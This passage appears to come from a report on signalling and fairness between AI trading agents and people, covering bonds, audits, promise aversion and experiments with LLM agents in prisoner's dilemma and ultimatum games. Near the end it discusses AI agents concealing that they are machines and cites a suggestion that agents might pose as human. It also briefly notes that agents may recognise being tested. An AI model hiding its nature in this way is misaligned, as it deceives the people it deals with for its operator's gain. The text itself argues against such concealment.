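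| Extra cost of the dearer symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None for either type | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 200 for high-quality senders, 1,500 for low-quality ones | 71% | 58% |

The last condition was the only one in which high-quality senders gained by using the more expensive symbol while low-quality senders lost by using it. The researchers separately varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for that symbol, got it free or received 100 forints for using it. Honesty was 60%, 57% and 59% respectively, and the differences were not significant.

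The experiment supports the correction, but the right costs did not make the signal reliable. Even in the last rounds of the favourable condition, only about 65% of high-quality senders used the costlier symbol, although over 90% of low-quality senders avoided it. Receivers were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People needed to learn what the symbols meant, and 20 rounds were too few for many of them.

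*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* models microbes in which only non-cooperators bear a cost for producing a basic signal. Liars, which signal without cooperating, appeared only when signalling and responding both had very low costs, and they remained almost negligible even then.

To deter false signals from the purchasing agents, a mimic's cost has to exceed its gain, but a reciprocator's cost can be zero. An upfront fee is the same for both, because the platform cannot tell them apart when it collects the money. Once they have acted, the platform can charge them different amounts.

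### Deposits that honest agents get back

A bond is a deposit that an agent loses if it is shown to have broken its word. Suppose that each purchasing agent leaves a deposit D with the platform, and that a broken promise is proved with probability q. Breaking a promise saves the agent c and costs it qD on average, so keeping the promise is at least as good if

D ≥ c / q.

If c = 1 and a broken promise has a one-in-four chance of being proved, the deposit has to be at least 4. An agent that keeps its word gets the full deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime.

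Unlike the fee, the bond doesn't depend on δ, so it deters false signals even in the last month of a contract, when there is no future cooperation to lose. The next table shows the deposit needed in that month.

| Chance of proving a breach (q) | Ordinary order | Order at ten times the usual stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 25% | 4 | 40 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |

Earlier in the contract, a smaller deposit is enough because an agent that cheats also risks losing future cooperation. If the firm always notices a missing part but can prove the breach only a quarter of the time, an agent that cheats on the large order saves 10 and loses future cooperation worth 8. The expected loss of the deposit only has to cover the remaining 2, so a deposit of 8 is enough, compared with 40 if no future cooperation were at stake. The extra deposit is one of the few protections against a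 patient opportunist, provided the firm asks for it before placing the unusual order.

A deposit of 4 would not keep mimics out. A mimic that cheats a reciprocator gains 3 and loses an average of 1 from its deposit, so it still nets 2. It would net the same by cooperating, so the deposit works only if the agent responds to incentives. Some agents do not, because they follow a fixed script or ignore their own announcements. To make such an agent unprofitable for its operator, the deposit has to be at least b/q, or 12.

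Someone also has to establish that a breach occurred. "We will deal fairly" is too vague for anyone to check, whereas a promise to release two parts by Friday can be compared with a delivery record. The person or program making the decision can also be wrong. If an honest agent loses its deposit with probability w each month, cheating adds only q − w to the chance of losing it, and the condition becomes

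D ≥ c / (q − w).

Suppose a cheat has a 25% chance of forfeiting its deposit each month (q) and an honest agent has a 5% chance of wrongly forfeiting its own (w). The wrongful forfeits raise the deposit needed to deter cheating from 4 to 5, and an honest agent loses 0.25 a month on average, an eighth of its gain from mutual cooperation. If the verifier cannot tell honest agents from cheats, q equals w and no deposit is large enough. Paying forfeited deposits to the partner makes this worse, because the partner then profits from false accusations.

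A system can do without a verifier if deceived agents impose the penalty themselves. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models agents that have no memory and no concern for their own truthfulness, but are willing to punish those that deceive them. Signals became reliable when the punishment was harsh enough, but deception persisted under milder punishment. Purchasing agents could punish deception by withholding payment, though a firm that relies on its own judgement may make the same mistakes as a poor verifier, or falsely claim to have been cheated.

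### Costly signals that lose their value

Costly signals can spread even when their cost is too low to deter anyone. Abolhasani and colleagues simulated 1,800 agents that had 100 possible signals. At the start of each simulation, every signal was given a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5 that was the same for all senders, and no signal had a meaning. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for responding to each one.

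In every generation, the agents met in random pairs, exchanged signals and played a single round. Agents that earned more left more offspring, and occasional mutations changed which signals an agent sent or how it responded to them. The researchers ran this process for 100,000 generations with each of three games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, a defector earns 4 more if its partner cooperates than if its partner defects. The highest signal cost was only an eighth of that, so no signal could separate cooperators from defectors as Spence described. Cooperation still survived, although defection was more common. In most meetings one agent cooperated and the other defected, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. The snowdrift game gave similar results. In the stag hunt (R = 5, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), nearly all agents soon cooperated.

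Abolhasani and colleagues explain the result by turnover among the signals, like the cycle of secret handshakes described earlier. A signal spreads while the cooperation it elicits is worth more than the signal costs, and another replaces it once too many of its senders defect. In the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, the leading signals kept changing. In the stag hunt, exploiting a cooperator earns a lower payoff than cooperating with it, so the population settled on a few low-cost signals and kept them. Across all three games, the net payoff from sending a signal predicted how common it was better than its cost did.

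To find out what sustained cooperation, the researchers wrote simpler equations that track only how common each signal is and how often agents cooperate with its senders. These equations reproduced the results for the stag hunt and snowdrift games, but in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation fell towards zero. Adding a bonus for rare signals restored partial cooperation. This shows that temporary protection of new signals would be enough to explain the simulations, but it doesn't rule out other factors, because the researchers set the bonus by hand and made it much larger in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other games.

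Abolhasani and colleagues treat a signal's value as a convention, which depends on how other agents currently respond to the signal and lasts until too many senders exploit it. In the older honest-signalling tradition, by contrast, a signal stays informative because it is tied to something real about the sender, and cheats either cannot produce it or lose too much by using it. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed in 1978 that signalling is closer to an arms race, in which senders try to manipulate receivers and receivers evolve to resist. Abolhasani and colleagues present their account as a complement to these older theories, suited to badges, styles and phrases that have little connection with the sender's quality.

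A firm can check which account fits a signal it relies on. Suppose a platform sells a "trusted trader" badge. If the badge works as Spence described, holders should keep their promises about as often in its third year as in its first. If it is a temporary convention, they should keep them less often as more agents buy it. The firm should therefore judge the badge by how its holders behaved in the past few months, whatever its price. A signal may become unreliable much faster among AI agents than in the simulation, because operators can copy it at once, whereas simulated agents discovered new signals through mutations that affected about one offspring in a thousand.

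### An internal cost of breaking one's word

People often keep promises when nobody would punish them for breaking them, apparently because breaking a promise feels bad. Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, ask how strong this aversion should be. In their model, two partners each promise a level of effort between 0 and 1 and then choose how much effort to make. If an agent's effort is x and its partner's is y, the agent's material payoff is

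xy − ax²/2,

where a is between 1 and 2 and sets how costly effort is. An agent with no aversion to breaking promises does best by choosing y/a, which is always less than its partner's effort. Each undercuts the other, and both end up making no effort.

An agent with an aversion of λ also loses λ/2 times the square of the gap between its promise and its effort. The next table applies their equations to two partners with the same aversion when a = 1.1. If both made full effort, each would earn 0.45.

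| Aversion (λ) | Effort each promises | Effort each makes | Material payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Promises have no effect | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperation collapses in the last row because both agents are bound too tightly to their promises. Each knows the other will do almost exactly what it promised, whatever happens next, so each can promise slightly less than its partner without provoking much of a response, and the promises fall to nothing. With a moderate aversion, an agent's promise is still credible, but the agent can reduce its effort if its partner promises too little.

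The donation game has a similar trap. If two agents meet only once and cannot break a promise, promising to donate commits an agent to donating, so each does better by promising nothing. An agent can avoid the trap by making a conditional promise, such as "I will release the part if you promise to release yours." An operator that wants a trustworthy agent should therefore not make it keep every promise regardless of what its partner does.

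Heller and Sturrock also let the level of aversion evolve, with agents copying those that earned the most. Populations settled on the highest level that still led both partners to promise full effort, about 7.8 in this example. This result assumes that partners can see each other's aversion. Heller and Sturrock's 2017 draft of *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* relaxes this assumption, though for simplicity either both partners see the other's aversion or neither does. If agents never see it, no effort survives in any equilibrium where all agents are alike, because an agent with less aversion earns more and its partners cannot tell. If there is any chance that both partners see it, some effort survives.

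The draft applies the model to two firms in a supply chain whose contract fixes the quantity of goods but cannot specify their quality. It suggests that competition would favour managers with some tendency to keep informal agreements. If those managers hand the work to AI agents, something in the agents has to replace that tendency.

A developer could train a model to treat a broken promise as a bad outcome in itself, or an operator could instruct its agent to accept losses up to a set limit to keep its word. Either would act like an internal cost, whether or not the agent feels anything. A tester can estimate that cost by varying how much the agent gains by breaking a promise. If the agent keeps its promises when it would gain 1 or 2 by breaking them, but usually breaks them when it would gain 5, the internal cost is between 2 and 5. The promise-breaking tests described earlier can't be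 used for this estimate because they kept the payoffs of each game fixed.

A partner will find it hard to observe an agent's internal cost. Heller and Sturrock suggest that agents could learn about each other's aversion from past behaviour or from earlier partners. With AI agents, that information can become outdated as soon as an operator changes the instructions. An internal cost therefore gives an operator good reason to trust its own agent, but others have little reason to rely on it unless an outsider can confirm which model and instructions are in use.

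### Which costs bind software

Firms care about money, time and reputation, but a program loses nothing when its deposit is forfeited. An external cost changes an agent's behaviour only if it falls on whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions, and if the agent takes it into account. An operator that posts a bond without telling its agent may lose the deposit before discovering that the agent is breaking promises.

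Computation is the easiest cost to impose, since a platform can require every agent to solve a hard puzzle before it makes an announcement. Nobody gets this cost back, so it has to exceed b for each partnership. If a part saves its recipient $3,000, each agent would have to spend more than $3,000 on computing time to start one partnership. That is impractical for parts, though it could work for agents that trade services worth a few cents. Computing costs also vary between operators. If a mimic's operator pays half as much for computing as everyone else, the puzzle has to cost honest agents more than 6, which rules it out when δ is 0.5.

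Deposits suit larger transactions better, because they can grow with the order and honest agents get them back. They work well when a neutral party can check the delivery, but poorly when it is hard to prove whether a promise was kept, such as a promise not to pass on a customer's confidential prices. Even an honest small firm may be unable to tie up 40 times its usual cost to guarantee one large order.

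An audit costs honest and dishonest agents the same amount, but dishonest ones are more likely to fail. Suppose a certificate is valid for ten partners and δ is 0.8. A mimic with a certificate gains 30 and a reciprocator gains 100. If the audit catches 90% of mimics, applying is worth 3 to a mimic on average, so a fee of 4 will deter it. The fee has to be more than 15 if the audit catches half of them, and more than 30 if it catches none. Since some agents may recognise that they are being tested, a firm should not assume that the catch rate is high.

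The threat of losing access to a platform does not harm honest agents as long as the platform does not expel them by mistake. An agent with ten lasting partners would lose future cooperation worth 80, far more than the 1 it would save by withholding a part. Even if the platform could prove only a quarter of breaches, the expected loss would be 20. The threat has much less effect on a newly registered mimic, which has no partnerships to lose and may be able to return under a new name. A platform could therefore ask newcomers for a deposit and reduce it as their trade with other members grows. It should raise the deposit again for an agent that is winding down its business or has just accepted an unusually large order.

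## Judging fairness signals between AI agents and people

The purchases discussed so far have had software on both sides. If one firm uses a human manager, the manager may not believe an AI agent's promise to deal fairly, or may believe it and take advantage of the agent, because a partner that is certain to cooperate is the easiest to exploit. A firm therefore needs to know both whether a machine's fairness signals are true and how people respond to them.

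Before LLM agents existed, researchers studied software that talks during repeated games. S#, a learning algorithm from 2018, chose its messages from a fixed list. Its developers tested versions of it in three user studies with 220 participants, and in the last one the screen didn't show whether a player's partner was a person or a program. The scripted messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it close to the level between two people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the ability to communicate may matter more than sophisticated learning. S# based its messages on the moves it planned to make, so it usually did what it said it would, which many of the human players did not.

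### Promises between strangers

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested LLM agents that could write freely. The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people. In three Chinese cities, 1,152 students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as Duffy and Feltovich and a new partner in every round. Each side sent two messages before choosing a move.

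Some participants played with other people and the rest with agents running on GPT-4. The agents had one of three sets of instructions. Cooperative agents were to maximise both players' payoffs, and selfish agents only their own. Fair agents were to maximise their own payoff while also caring about fairness and their partner's payoff, though somewhat less than their own. Half of the participants knew whether they were playing with people or "intelligent machines", while the rest knew only that a partner could be either.

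The next table covers the participants who knew what their partner was. The last two columns show estimates of each side's earnings per round after they agreed to cooperate, assuming that the two sides chose independently.

| Partner | Agreements the partner broke | Agreements the participant broke | Partner's points | Participant's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 45.2% | 45.2% | 51 | 51 |
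| Fair agent | 9.6% | 56.8% | 38 | 71 |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68.2% | 29 | 77 |
| Selfish agent | 71.7% | 79.2% | 41 | 46 |

Fair agents kept about nine in ten of their promises, so their signals were much more reliable than those of the people they played with. They reached agreements in 87.5% of rounds, more than the other agents did. Overall, participants cooperated about 4 percentage points less often with fair agents than with people, a difference that was not significant. They cooperated 17 points less often with cooperative agents than with people, and 27 points less often with selfish ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcame the machine penalty.

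That result is less encouraging for the firm that runs the agent. After an agreement, a fair agent earned an estimated 38 points a round, slightly less than the 40 it would have earned if both sides had always defected. Participants broke more than half of their agreements with it, and most of the gains from its honesty went to them. A selfish agent earned an estimated 41 points. A firm that chose its agent by these earnings would pick the selfish one, even though people trusted it least.

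Participants rated their partners' trustworthiness from −3 to 3. Cooperative agents averaged 2.4, fair agents 1.5, other people −0.6 and selfish agents −1.4. So participants knew which agents kept their word, but they cheated the cooperative agents more often than the fair ones. Participants' expectations of how often others in their group would cooperate predicted their own cooperation better than trust did. They expected the most cooperation in the groups that played with fair agents.

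Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. They compare this behaviour to strong reciprocity, in which someone cooperates only as long as the other side does. Game theory experts who read the fair agents' reasoning attributed most of the broken promises to a fear of being cheated or a dislike of unequal results.

This finding is not a good reason for an operator to make its agent break promises at random. The analysis pools all three kinds of agent, and most of those that occasionally broke a promise were fair agents, whose messages and instructions also differed from the others'. Participants also changed partners every round, so they could not learn from a broken promise to treat that agent better next time.

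The main comparison is also between students in different cities, because when participants knew what their partners were, the sessions with fair agents took place in Xi'an and all the others in Kunming. When participants did not know, the sessions with people and with fair agents both took place in Xi'an, and cooperation with the two again differed by only about 2 points. That makes the similarity between fair agents and people more convincing. The advantage of fair over cooperative agents is less certain, because those sessions were always in different cities. The advantage also shrank from 13 points to 4, and was no longer significant, when participants did not know what their partner was.

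### Talking to the same partner again

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, nobody could lose a partner's future cooperation by cheating. Anwar and Georgalos made this possible by having 126 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each round. The participants knew that they were playing with an AI, which had no memory of earlier games. Some chatted with it before every round and others only before the first round of each game. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned 0.

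With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 35%. When that chance is 80%, opening with cooperation is the better choice if a player is at least about 27% sure that its partner is playing grim trigger. (The paper gives 40%, apparently because it counts a lone cooperator's loss as 30 points instead of 17.) Cooperation should therefore have been fairly easy to start.

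The table compares these results with an earlier experiment in which 108 people played the same game with each other.

| Partner and timing of chat | Cooperation in games 1–3 | Cooperation in games 5–7 | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, before the first round only | 79.1% | 82.6% | 81.2% |
| Person, before the first round only | 60.3% | 94.0% | 76.8% |
| AI, before every round | 82.6% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
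| Person, before every round | 73.6% | 98.8% | 87.2% |

The paper reports that overall cooperation was higher with the AI whether players chatted once or before every round, but its own table shows this only for the single chat, where the difference was not significant. The change over time is clearer. People began cautiously with each other and ended up cooperating almost completely, while cooperation with the AI started high and stayed at about 82%. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by about 11 percentage points between people and by less than 1 point with the AI.

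GPT-5.2's choices gave people little reason for this caution. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best fitted those choices and found that the model mainly behaved as if it were playing tit for tat or grim trigger, and never as if it were always defecting. Against a partner that plays tit for tat, a person who always cooperates can expect 150 points per game. Defecting in the first round, accepting the punishment and then cooperating again earns 133. A person who defected against GPT-5.2 to earn more would therefore usually have earned less.

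The same method suggests that people used more guarded strategies with the AI. In the last three games with a single chat, grim trigger was the most common strategy against the AI, at 49%, while tit for tat was the most common against people, at 55%. When people could talk to each other before every round, 71% seemed to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 12% of those who talked to the AI. These estimates are less certain than the cooperation rates because unconditional cooperation, tit for tat and grim trigger all produce identical moves until someone defects, which leaves relatively few rounds to distinguish them.

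People also committed to cooperating more often when writing to the AI, in 26% to 30% of their messages, compared with 5% to 9% of messages to other people. Emotional or social messages were less common with the AI when players chatted once, but about equally common when they chatted every round. Anwar and Georgalos interpret the overall pattern as cooperation based more on conditional rules than on trust. That fits the results, but the participants came from different laboratories, and those playing with the AI had more time to chat. No group played the AI without chatting, so the experiment cannot show how much the AI's messages raised cooperation.

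When a firm's agent deals with a human manager, an expectation of future trade matters more than another reassuring message. After the first conversation, further talk with the AI added almost nothing. These experiments measured how people treated the AI, but not whether its behaviour made them fairer to other people. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 experiment by Harrell and Traeger in which bots' behaviour carried over into people's later dealings with each other. Evolutionary models have examined in more depth how such effects might spread through a population.

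### AI agents that reward fair offers

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models people who play the ultimatum game with each other and with a minority of AI agents. Everyone plays both roles, so each person has an offer, the share they propose to give away, and a demand, the smallest share they will accept. People copy others who earn more and occasionally try a slightly different offer or demand. If they do not know what their partners have accepted before, the population drifts towards making and accepting offers of almost nothing.

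The AI agents try to change this in two ways. When a person makes an offer, x, the agent accepts it with probability

A(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ(t − x))).

Here t is the offer that the agent accepts half the time, and θ sets how sharply the acceptance rate rises around that offer. With t at 0.25 and θ at 100, the agent almost always rejects an offer of 20% and accepts one of 30%. When the agent makes the offer, it estimates the person's demand and offers exactly that. This rewards people for demanding more, while the acceptance rule rewards them for offering more.

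Suppose that a share m of a person's encounters are with AI agents and that everyone's offer equals everyone's demand. Raising offers slightly is worthwhile until

(1 − x)A′(x) = A(x) + (1 − m)/m.

The left side is the gain from raising the offer, which is the extra chance that an AI agent accepts multiplied by the share the proposer keeps. The right side is the loss. A(x) is the money given away to AI agents that would have accepted anyway, and (1 − m)/m is the money given away to people, who would also have accepted. If one encounter in ten is with an AI agent, that last term is 9, so acceptance by AI agents has to rise very steeply for fairness to persist, with θ above about 50 when t is 0.25. If acceptance rises less steeply, a person gives away more in encounters with other people than they gain from the AI agents.

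The population can settle into one of three outcomes, depending on where it starts. The figures below come from the paper's equations with t = 0.25, θ = 100, AI agents in one of every ten encounters, and perfect estimates of what people demand. The payoff is what a person earns on average from playing each role once.

| Outcome | Offer | Demand | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness | 27% | 27% | 0.99 |
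| General selfishness | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Fairness towards AI agents only | 29% | 50% | 0.12 |

"General fairness" here means offers just above the AI agents' threshold, not an equal split. If an operator sets the threshold at 25%, people learn to offer about 27%.

In the third outcome, which Cimpeanu and Stewart call unintended consequences, nobody deliberately treats AI agents better than people. Everyone offers 29%, which the AI agents accept, but everyone also demands 50%, so people reject every offer from each other. AI agents still reach deals with everyone because they offer each person what that person demands. The demands keep rising because, once people have stopped reaching deals with each other, a person who demands more loses no deals with other people and gets more from the AI agents. People end up far worse off than under general selfishness, where they still reach deals with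 each other.

This collapse depends on people changing their behaviour in tiny steps. Someone who offers 30% instead of 29% still fails to satisfy anyone who demands 50%. But someone who jumped to an offer of 50% would reach a deal whenever they proposed, and their payoff would rise from 0.12 to 0.55. Others would then have reason to copy them. Real people can make such jumps, so the third outcome may be less stable in practice than in the model.

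The AI agents can also avoid this problem by raising their threshold to one half. The model caps both offers and demands at 50%, so a high enough threshold raises offers to the same limit as demands, and people begin to accept each other's offers again.

The paper labels its cases inconsistently. Its results section defines Case I as successful nudging, Case II as general selfishness and Case III as fairness towards AI agents only. It then says that only the first two cases occur at a threshold of 0.5, but contradicts its own definition by describing Case II as "corresponding to complete fairness". The methods section swaps the labels for Cases I and II, calling success Case II and failure Case I. The supplement clarifies that both successful and failed nudging remain possible at 0.5, so this threshold rules out the third outcome but does not guarantee fairness.

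A population in which everyone offers nothing is particularly hard to change. A slightly higher offer almost never satisfies a strict AI agent, so it gains nothing. A more tolerant agent, with θ at 10, rewards small improvements, but by the formula, more than about 61% of encounters must then involve AI agents to overcome selfishness. Agents that gradually raised their threshold might do better here than either, although Cimpeanu and Stewart keep the rule fixed.

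### When the agent says that it is artificial

In the calculations above, people do not know which partners are artificial. Cimpeanu and Stewart then let AI agents disclose that they are artificial. People who know this may change both their offers and their demands, while an agent that discloses may learn more about what people will accept. The agent's average payoff is linear in how often it discloses, so it does best by either always or never disclosing.

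Suppose a person offers 40% and demands 40%, and the AI agent makes an acceptable offer 80% of the time. If disclosure raises that rate to 82% and the person behaves as before, the agent gains 0.012. But if θ is 10 and t is 0.25, that gain disappears if the person cuts their offer from 40% to about 39%. Even a slight machine penalty would therefore make concealment more profitable.

Cimpeanu and Stewart are more optimistic, concluding that agents can do as well as possible without deception in a wide range of circumstances. However, their condition for disclosure contains a sign error that treats a person who demands more from a known AI agent as one who demands less, so it overstates the case for disclosure whenever people become more demanding. They also judge disclosure by the agent's payoff, which doesn't measure whether disclosure is good for people.

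An extension to repeated donation games measures how many of an AI agent's possible strategies would give a person an acceptable share of the total payoff. If the benefit of helping is 1.5 times its cost and the person insists on 40% of the total, only about 0.01% of strategies that respond to the previous round provide that share. Disclosure usually makes such strategies even rarer, unless people become more tolerant or cooperation becomes more valuable once they know.

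### Refusing low offers or making fair ones

In hiring, the employer usually makes the offer and the applicant usually responds, so it may matter which side the AI agents are on. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) modelled 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers who never exchange roles. Proposers offer either half of the money or a tenth. Receivers either accept any offer or refuse the low one. The researchers added AI agents that were either proposers that always offer half or receivers that always refuse a tenth.

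A proposer who offers half always keeps 0.5, while one who offers a tenth keeps 0.9 if the receiver accepts and nothing if the receiver refuses. Offering a tenth therefore earns less on average than offering half when more than four-ninths of receivers, or about 44%, refuse the low offer. Each AI receiver that refuses low offers brings the population closer to that threshold.

AI proposers that always offer half do not have a comparable effect, because they give people no reason to become stricter. A receiver who refuses low offers gets the same half from these agents as one who accepts everything, and loses 0.1 whenever a person makes a low offer. If every proposer offered half for a while, receivers who accept anything would earn as much as strict ones and could become more common by chance, which would make low offers profitable again.

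The number of AI agents needed to produce fairness depends on how consistently people copy the more successful strategy. When copying is almost random, a single AI receiver is enough in the model, because people sometimes copy it and it never copies them. This is weak evidence about the effect of refusing offers, since payoffs hardly influence whom people copy. When copying is most consistent in the model, AI proposers have no effect, but Song and colleagues report that about 58 AI receivers produce fairness among both proposers and receivers.

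The payoffs suggest that 58 AI receivers may be too few if everyone starts by making and accepting low offers. A low offer would then earn 0.9 × 100/158, or 0.57, which is still more than the 0.5 from a fair offer. If every human receiver kept accepting, more than 80 AI receivers would be needed to bring the figure below 0.5. With 58, at least 13 of the 100 human receivers would also have to refuse. But when all human proposers make low offers, a receiver who accepts them earns 0.1 more than one who refuses. Under the strongest selection, a receiver who accepts copies one who refuses only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

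The paper also reports that 20 AI receivers and 38 AI proposers together work as well as 58 AI receivers. This result is even harder to reconcile with the payoffs, because a low offer would earn 0.75 if no person refused. The advantage of receivers over proposers follows directly from the payoffs, but the exact numbers are less certain.

### Offering only what each person will insist on

Song and colleagues improved the AI proposer by letting it predict what each receiver will accept. It offers half to receivers who would refuse a tenth, and a tenth to everyone else. Now it pays to be strict. If all human proposers make low offers and there are M AI proposers, a strict receiver earns 0.5 from each AI agent and nothing from people, while a tolerant one earns 0.1 from everybody. Strictness earns more if

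0.5M > 0.1(100 + M),

which means that M has to be more than 25. The paper reports that about 8 are enough under the strongest selection. With 8, strictness earns more only after more than 68 of the 100 human proposers have begun to offer half. Eight predicting agents could therefore help keep a fair population fair, but the payoffs alone do not explain how they would get an unfair one started.

A fair offer from such an agent shows that it expects the other party to refuse a lower one. It isn't evidence of how the agent would treat someone who needs the money and would accept a tenth of the total. In a human workforce, this method would pay the least to the people least able to walk away. It may eventually raise everyone's demands, but tolerant people receive unfair offers in the meantime.

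### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes these predictions are always right. If the AI agent misjudges strict and tolerant receivers equally often, the number needed rises quickly. The next table applies the payoffs to a population where every human proposer makes low offers.

| Correct predictions | AI proposers needed before strictness pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 26 |
| 90% | 33 |
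| 80% | 46 |
| 70% | 77 |
| 55% or less | No number is enough |

When the agent's predictions are inaccurate, strict receivers miss too many fair offers and tolerant ones get too many by mistake. Everyone would also gain by claiming to refuse low offers if the agent based its predictions on what people say, so it would have to rely on their past refusals.

The AI agents' fixed behaviour is just as important. A receiver agent that refuses an offer of a tenth loses 0.1 each time, and its operator may never recover the money, because every receiver benefits from fairer offers. If operators replaced unprofitable agents as readily as people in the model copy successful people, these agents would disappear before they changed anyone's behaviour. A firm that wants its purchasing agent to refuse unfair discounts has to accept these losses in advance. A trade association or regulator might have more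 reason to pay for them than a single firm.

Song and colleagues note that people in experiments often refuse low offers from each other, so human receivers are probably less tolerant than a population that starts out accepting everything. If 30 of the 100 human receivers already refuse an offer of a tenth, 27 AI receivers are enough to make low offers unprofitable. If 45 refuse, no AI agents are needed. A firm should measure how often people in its own market refuse low offers before deciding what AI agents could add.

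It is plausible that people copy success when they can see what others earn, as traders on one platform might, but less so for salaries or private discounts. In the model, people can also copy AI agents as readily as they copy each other. However, the students who played with fully cooperative agents thought them very trustworthy but exploited them instead of copying them. This supports the models' conclusion that generosity alone does little to spread fairness, although the experiment did not test refusals in an ultimatum game.

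Real offers are not limited to a half or a tenth. If the low offer is 0.3, it earns the proposer less than offering half once 29% of receivers refuse it, but each receiver who refuses now gives up 0.3 rather than 0.1. Across the combinations that Song and colleagues tried, raising the low offer made general fairness less likely. A moderately unfair proposer may therefore be harder to resist than a very unfair one.

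### Whether more cooperation can justify hiding the machine

Anwar and Georgalos cite several experiments from 2025 in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. An operator might argue that hiding an agent's identity as an AI corrects a prejudice and leaves both sides better off. Cimpeanu and Stewart note that any deception in their model is meant to produce fair outcomes, and suggest that agents should perhaps sometimes play a human role to promote fairness in anonymous settings.

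Much depends on who receives the extra money from cooperation. In the students' prisoner's dilemma, a participant who cooperates earns 10 points less if the partner also cooperates and 30 less if the partner defects, while the partner earns 60 or 40 more, respectively. If the participant cooperates only because they wrongly believe their partner is human, the AI agent's operator gains at their expense. In a long relationship, both sides can profit from cooperation that began partly because the person didn't know their partner was a machine, but that person still cannot decide whether they want a relationship with a machine.

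Concealing that an agent is a machine may not produce more cooperation. In Xi'an, where all the sessions with fair agents took place, participants kept 43% of their agreements with these agents when they knew they were dealing with machines and 37% when they did not. One of the groups that knew was several years older on average, so knowing may not have caused the difference, but the comparison does not support the idea that fair agents need to be concealed. Most participants who were left uncertain could also tell afterwards whether their partners had been people or machines.

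The risk of discovery reduces the benefit further. Suppose that a purchasing agent earns 1.8 a month from a human manager who knows that it is artificial and 2 from one who does not, with δ at 0.8. Disclosure is then worth 9 and successful concealment is worth 10. If the manager has a 5% chance of discovering the truth each month and stops cooperating when that happens, concealment is worth only

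2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 8.3.

Concealment no longer benefits the operator once the monthly chance of discovery exceeds about 2.8%. But in a single meeting, discovery may come too late to hurt the operator, so self-interest alone will not make agents honest there, where people most need to know what is being concealed.

Hidden agents could also damage trust between people. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew their partners were human broke 45.2% of their agreements. Those who also had human partners, but had heard they might be machines, broke 54.5%. The two groups were in different cities, so this is only weak evidence that doubt about who is human makes people less honest with each other. If it does, hiding an agent may benefit only its operator, while the harm extends to people who have never dealt with the agent.

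A firm that worries about the machine penalty can reduce its partner's uncertainty without hiding anything. It can say that its agent is artificial, state the lowest offer the agent will accept, and let the manager check past deliveries.
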